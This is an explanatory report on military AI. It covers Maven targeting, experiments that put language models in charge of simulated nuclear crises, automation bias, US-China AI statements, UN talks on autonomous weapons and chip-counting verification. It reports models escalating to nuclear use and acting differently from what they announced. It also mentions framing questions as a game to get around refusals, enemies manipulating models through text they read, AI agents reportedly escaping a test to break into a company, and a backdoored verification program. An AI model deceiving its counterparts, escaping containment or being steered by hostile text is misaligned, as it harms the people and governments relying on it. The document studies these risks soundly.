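Building fabs in the United States would make an attack on Taiwan less useful for slowing American AI, but it would also give the United States less reason to defend the island. In Fearon's nuclear auction, the side that cares more can bid higher, and China already seems to care a great deal about Taiwan. If Chinese leaders did see an attack as a way to hold the United States back, they would have a reason to act before the replacement fabs in Arizona and Ohio were ready.

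## Experiments that put AI models in charge of simulated crises

A leader deciding whether to attack a rival's data centres or blockade Taiwan would probably get some of the information, and perhaps some of the options, from AI. Armed forces already use it to find targets and prepare decisions. Since 2024 researchers have also put large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of imaginary countries to see how they behave in a crisis. The models escalated in many of these games, sometimes to nuclear war, but in other tests they almost never chose a nuclear attack. Much of this difference comes from the design of the tests.

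### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, is the best-known military system of this kind. It is named after Project Maven, an earlier effort to build software that searches drone video for possible targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the system combines computer vision, which recognises objects in images, with other data to help officers identify targets. Software of this type can also draft alternative plans, choose routes for troops and allocate supplies, and a commander then decides whether to strike.

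Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. A five-year contract in 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), so the Pentagon will find it harder to do without. Poland has also bought it (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

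Maven's main attraction is speed. With Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn and colleagues, Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. These figures measure staffing and speed, but not how often Maven proposed a wrong target or how often a commander rejected one.

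People also decide, earlier and less visibly, how certain the software's output must be before anyone acts on it. According to early reports, Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to check each target proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

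Language models do work closer to deciding whether to threaten nuclear war than to recognising a missile launcher in a photograph. The Pentagon tested five of them on military planning in 2023, before it adopted Claude or began its Agent Network project.

### The first experiments with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model summarized the consequences for all eight to read before the next day. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started each simulation with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

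All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These arms races look like the reaction to a rival that *k* represents in Richardson's equation, but the researchers had built some of the conflict into the game by giving certain countries the aim of changing the world order. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only one of the five not trained to follow human preferences, and Rivera and colleagues warned that it did not represent the models companies sell.

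In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues added human players for comparison, giving language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study itself, as quoted by Touchent (2026) in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, says more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change a good deal with the scenario. Payne adds that the models took little account of differences between opponents. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser, because much of managing a crisis is judging a particular opponent.

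### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more detailed experiment with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

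In each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

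The table shows how often each model reached three levels of nuclear escalation, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, after choosing a wide campaign of nuclear strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. The models usually stopped short of all-out nuclear war, whereas human leaders since 1945 have held back from any nuclear use.

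The announcements let Payne study deception. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust to it. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time, and in one game it wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". But the briefing had described the leader of Gemini's country as unpredictable, so Gemini may have been playing the part it was given. The briefings can't explain the differences between the models, since all three had the same ones and played both sides.

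Results differed between open-ended games and games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 so rarely carried out its threats. We can't tell whether GPT-5.2 had planned this or changed course when it was about to lose. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including a threat to the regime's survival, so the time limit may not fully explain the difference in results.

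Threats often failed, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. The game's rules are a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions moved towards defeat. Deaths did not figure in any of the victory conditions.

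### Later tests, some with much more restraint

In August 2026 researchers at CSIS and Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 151 short scenarios, half about nuclear escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of a few options in each. They varied the country being advised and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Scale AI sells AI for military use and so has an interest in the subject, but the scenarios and answers are public.

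Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's, so a change of model can't explain its restraint here. The rates differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would have a 28 per cent chance of using them at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. That is still well below the 64 to 86 per cent in Payne's games. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the models in those games faced an opponent who kept escalating and a score that rewarded them for doing the same.

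The benchmark's results on nuclear threats are less reassuring. The models recommended threatening nuclear attack in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but the models' answers were also inconsistent. All five of a model's answers to the same question on escalation matched only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others.

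Touchent tested how much the language a question is asked in matters. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and launching a nuclear attack always won. When the country was already winning easily and did not need to attack, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When the country was losing, Opus launched in 90 per cent of English runs.

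Sonnet's launch rate in the easy version fell from 40 per cent with an English prompt to zero when the whole prompt was in Japanese. In a further experiment that kept the English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, which is plausible but hard to check without the training data. The gap between the two English results is more worrying for anyone planning to rely on such a model, because a single added sentence about how to reason, which said nothing about strategy, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

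Instructions can also make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its choice of words less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

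Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten games for each setting are too little evidence for that. They also didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so some of the drop in escalation could have come from countries making concessions. But the experiment does show that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed, and that a careful user can reduce it with little effort.

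Models can also be cautious about real events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to forecast the war with Iran. They tended to rate a nuclear explosion as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as more plausible. However, predicting what governments will do is easier to get right than deciding for one of them, because a forecaster can usually do well by expecting leaders to avoid disaster.

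### What the games can show

A model may treat a game as fiction. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences, but the countries were named after colours, and a model could well have guessed that the scenario was invented. Touchent instead presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. People also play board games to win, without concern for the losing side. However, a staff officer whose request was refused could also present the decision as a game, and armed forces can obtain versions of the models with looser rules.

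The design of a game can also produce the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, and the benchmark left out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 19 per cent of answers on escalation, often to combine diplomacy with some form of pressure. Neither study had human players, so neither can show that people would have done better. Research from before language models existed, cited by Rivera and colleagues, found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the players felt the weight of their decisions less.

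For these reasons, the percentages are poor forecasts of what a model would do in a real crisis. They are much better evidence that its behaviour can change with small details of the prompt, the time limit or the opponent. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, whereas a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. Those are single games, but they suggest that a government could not learn from testing one model by itself how a crisis between two AI-advised states would go. An enemy could also exploit this sensitivity. Rendall and colleagues point out that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier models, and a planning system that reads intercepted messages will read text that an enemy wrote.

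The most obvious objection to Payne's and Rivera's games is that they simulate an arrangement nobody wants, since no armed force has said it would let a model make such decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear use.

### How advice can become the decision

Rivera and colleagues answered this objection before most of the later experiments. If a crisis produces more information than people can absorb, they may come to approve the model's proposals with little thought, leaving the model in effect in charge. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes the same argument about officers who are formally "in the loop" but have too little time to question the software. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to shorten that time further by speeding up the automation of war.

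This argument depends on how people treat automated advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report an experiment on this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

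The people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a modest background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. The paper interprets this as overconfidence among people who know a little. But the figures include changes that followed correct advice, so they measure how much people rely on AI and are only indirect evidence of who relies on it too much.

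Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to follow it about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences such as skill at the task. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the AI or analyst had been tested.

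The paper also concludes that both groups rejected good advice far too often, in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to believe because the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations, even though they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

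The lower rate among cadets is encouraging, and training may well explain part of it. But everyone in these experiments had to answer before seeing the advice. An officer using Maven often sees the proposed target first, and it is harder to judge an object independently once a screen has labelled it an enemy launcher. The cadets also had no commander waiting for an answer, and they made ten decisions in a session rather than hundreds in a day.

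Better software does not necessarily solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, presumably because they stop checking. Suppose a system proposes *N* targets a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the people reviewing them catch a share *c* of the errors. The number of wrong strikes each day is then

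*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

A more accurate targeting system can do much more harm than a less accurate one, even when a person approves every target. In a hypothetical case, a system proposes 20 targets a day with a 10 per cent error rate, and reviewers catch nine errors in ten. This results in one wrong strike every five days. If a better system proposes 400 targets a day with a 5 per cent error rate, but its hurried and trusting reviewers catch only half the errors, there are ten wrong strikes a day.

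Distrusting a machine can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down. Officers need to know when a system tends to be wrong, so training them simply to doubt it would be a mistake. Maven's users can learn this by comparing thousands of proposed targets with what was really there, but no government has a record of nuclear crises that ended in war against which to check a model's advice.

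One partial safeguard is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation, as the cadets did. But this takes time, and armed forces bought these systems largely to save time.

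## What states have agreed, and what could be checked

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of the most serious military decisions. Most of these promises are political statements that a leader can abandon without breaking any law, and other states have no agreed way to check whether they are kept. The United States and China have dealt with the subject mainly in meetings between their presidents, while many other countries have pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

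### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks. A month earlier, Biden had forbidden the US government to use AI to bypass its nuclear launch procedures.

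The Lima wording covers the decision to launch but not the steps that lead to it. A president could keep the final say and still rely on software to detect an attack, judge its size and recommend a response. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suspect that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to build something similar. By most accounts, though, the Soviet system left the last step to officers in a bunker, who would have acted on its sensor data. That arrangement would arguably satisfy the Lima wording.

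Neither country signed anything binding in Lima or agreed to inspections. The promise is fairly believable anyway, because no leader wants to lose control of his own nuclear weapons. Both sides also gave up very little by making it, so it's poor evidence that they would accept limits on something they want to do.

### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first US dialogue with China on AI under Trump.

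Xi urged safeguards for AI when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Washington then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported that month. China's account was more tentative. In *‘Always under human control’*, Stan (2026) reports Xi's message that the two sides "can continue" a dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Translation may explain some of the difference, but China described something the two countries could do rather than a new institution.

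An incident channel could be useful even if Washington and Beijing agree on nothing else. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an early call from Washington might prevent retaliation. The call would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would also describe it as an accident.

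A crisis hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have tended to see such channels as something to withhold when they are angry, which is when American officials most want to use them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

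Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Publicly, Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump said after the meeting that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further in a television interview on 20 November, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length. Bessent described the agreement in three ways, and they would have very different effects on a drone that finds its own targets. ("SI" is the administration's name for AI.)

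| Account of the agreement | Would it rule out such a drone? |
|---|---|
| Bessent: people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Yes, if taken literally |
| Bessent: SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Only if its attack counted as major |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a person involved | No, provided that a person had started the operation |
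| China: AI "always under human control" | It depends on what counts as control |

The broadest version, taken literally, would also outlaw the automatic guns that have protected American ships since 1980. The narrowest version would change almost nothing, because no armed force proposes to let software start a major operation. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and officials could say this satisfies any of the four versions.

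Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's phrase was not new, since Xi had called in September for AI to stay under human control. Bessent may have been reporting a real private understanding, or he may have presented a familiar Chinese slogan as a concession. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have an early chance to put it in writing.

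Four days before the interview, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that when a government tries to reassure a rival, its actions will count for more than its words if the two don't match. Chinese officials have little reason to treat the agreement as separate from competition over AI, particularly when the promise is unwritten and the chip rule has been published.

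### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly first adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. A year later the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

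These resolutions called for reports, consultations and further work. They are not binding, so a large majority may reflect how easy it is to vote yes more than what states would accept in a treaty. Russia and India objected partly because they wanted to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a proposal, whereas the General Assembly can adopt a resolution despite objections.

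In November 2023, the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons received a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). States could therefore work on the content without settling whether it would ever be law. The group's Dutch chair said in a briefing that this was its first three-year mandate and that states wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

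### The November 2026 review conference

The members of the convention then met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Before the meeting, Travers asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026) whether it would be another missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

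Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. They argued that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states in favour. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

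The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Under the consensus rule, opposition from these and other military powers blocked treaty negotiations. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate an international instrument", and put off deciding whether the result would be binding.

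The Swiss president of the conference called the mandate a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it did not clearly provide for negotiating a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called it diluted. The wording shows some progress, because the group will now write an instrument rather than just elements of one. But states have discussed the subject under the convention for more than ten years, and at the end of 2028 any one of them will still be able to reject a binding text.

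The American and Russian position has some merit. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon, and a well-designed autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a frightened 19-year-old soldier. However, the existing rules depend on someone judging whether an attack is lawful. When a swarm's software picks the targets, it's unclear who made that judgement, and a rule specifying this would help.

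Supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the objectors. States did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) mentions a meeting on cluster munitions in Laos this autumn. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Since 2025, Lithuania has left the cluster munitions treaty, and Lithuania, Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia have left the landmine treaty, all because they fear Russia. Such a treaty might still make autonomous weapons disreputable, but the states most likely to field them would be outside it, and members that felt threatened could leave.

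### Why AI is hard to inspect

Russia and the United States might refuse a treaty even if they liked its terms, because neither could tell whether the other was obeying it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian versions look alike and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

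Checking an agreement on AI would be manageable if military uses were easy to tell from civilian ones, or if the technology were confined to a small industry. Warships and bombers look different from ferries and airliners, so a rival can count them from outside. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but nuclear material stays within a small, specialised industry, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a power station without learning much about the host's tanks and aircraft.

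Inspectors would have to look inside an AI system to know what it was for. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model, which would expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. A state would accept an inspection only if it gained more from the agreement than it lost through what the inspection revealed. At a nuclear power station, some level of access is both enough to catch cheating and tolerable to the state. Vaynman and Volpe think no such level exists for general AI models, so they reject proposals for an atomic energy agency for AI.

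They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to tell from civilian machines. An operator could retrain a fleet of farm drones for reconnaissance or attack within hours, instead of the months such conversions used to take. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation could carry missiles and look much like any other.

### A cartel of states and companies

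Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately making military AI look different from civilian AI, and cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Other states could then tell the two apart. Military AI models might similarly run on separate networks or special chips, carry a digital watermark, or record their reasoning in a form that people can audit.

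Vaynman and Volpe propose that a small group of leading states and companies set and enforce rules for military AI together. They call the group a cartel because members would have privileges that outsiders lacked. Anyone who wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the group's standards, just as buyers of nuclear technology from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must accept safeguards. They think the United States couldn't impose such rules alone, and that a deal with China would leave out other capable states and the companies that build the models.

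Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders rely on customs officers in 86 countries to run a certification scheme that the traders could not run alone. Governments are big buyers of AI, so they could offer AI companies similar rewards.

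Missile silos are a weaker precedent for watermarking military AI models than they seem. Armed forces put missiles in silos to protect them, which also made them visibly different from civilian rockets. A watermark has no such military benefit, and it could help an enemy recognise the system. Its presence would show that a model is military, but a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so inspectors would still have to examine supposedly civilian models.

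Current military policy also works against separating military from commercial technology. The Pentagon wants the best commercial models quickly and with few restrictions, and China's policy of military-civil fusion deliberately mixes the military and civilian sectors. Separate military chips would probably fall behind commercial ones, as they did by the 1970s.

Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that their cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its rivals, cheating brings only small or brief benefits, and the rules do not reveal companies' important secrets. People who want to race to AGI do not think the first condition holds. The cartel would therefore be most workable if winning the race mattered little, though it could still reduce suspicion over drones and other weapons that nobody expects to give a decisive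 advantage.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could avoid many of these secrets by checking hardware. A model is a file that anyone can copy, but training a very large one takes thousands of physical machines. The number of chips needed is

*N* = *C* / (*f* × *u* × *t*)

where *C* is the number of operations in the training run, *f* is a chip's top speed in operations per second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100, which can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips.

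A stock of 29,000 advanced chips would be hard to hide. At $25,000 each, the chips cost more than $700 million. With their servers, they draw between 41 and 58 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 to 50,000 American homes, and all of that power leaves the building as heat. Only a few companies could have made them. Advanced chips depend on specialised factories, so they have the choke points that Vaynman and Volpe say AI lacks, although the claim is true of finished models. Inspectors could use the records of TSMC and the three memory makers to list nearly every chip to look for.

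An inspector wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose an operator declares 29,000 and has secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere. If the inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰

or about 95 per cent. Serial numbers would not be enough, because smugglers have reportedly copied them. A secret key built into each chip, which it uses to sign a reply, would be much harder to copy.

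A chip's response time could also help show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer. The operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. This would work well for checking that a chip sold to Malaysia is still in the region, but it can't find a chip that its owner has disconnected.

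The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, enough for 22 runs of this size at once. China would have to declare chips that it wasn't supposed to have, and Washington would have to treat the declaration as cooperation rather than as evidence for prosecutors. TSMC's records also wouldn't cover the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, so inspectors would need access to Chinese fabs.

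### When the threshold is too high

Developers can train capable models with far fewer operations than in this example. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token (piece of text), times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the example, so an agreement that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered V3.

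Governments could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have many more buildings to look for.

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power, in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 to 58 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 to 6 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

A cluster of 2,900 chips is still a substantial data centre, but 290 would fit in a large room and use no more power than some office buildings. Developers can also use fewer chips by taking longer. Over 300 days, the largest run in the table needs fewer than 10,000.

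Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips needed. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 4,900 in a year and 800 in two years. A fixed threshold would therefore soon miss models that governments had meant it to cover.

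Counting chips can still be useful, because a company trying to lead the field needs them for thousands of experiments and for running its finished models, as well as for one final training run. Inspectors could therefore learn more from a developer's total stock of chips than from its largest run. An agreement to limit or declare that total would be harder to evade than one covering only single runs, though it would also restrict much harmless business.

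### Telling a weapons model from a civilian one

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were being used for. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and they would repeat small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the records. This could reveal an undeclared training run without giving inspectors permanent access to everything in the data centre.

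Inspecting hardware would be much less help in deciding whether a model was a weapon. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair a hospital's network or to break into it. An inspector who saw only the hardware couldn't have told Claude Gov, the version for American agencies, from the ordinary product. Adapting a general model to military work also takes far fewer chips than training it. A state could train a general model openly under inspection, then copy it to a secure site and adapt it there.

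Counting chips could help check promises about quantity, such as a limit on large training runs or a duty to announce them, but not the promises that leaders have made. Checking the Lima statement would require a state to let a rival examine its nuclear command system, which no nuclear power would allow. Inspectors checking a ban on autonomous attacks would need access to the software in every drone, and the owner could replace it the day after the inspection.

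Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. In principle, two governments could let a program examine a secret system inside a sealed room, report only whether the system complied, and then erase everything it had seen. That would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, but each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the program, for instance by training it to misbehave on a hidden cue.
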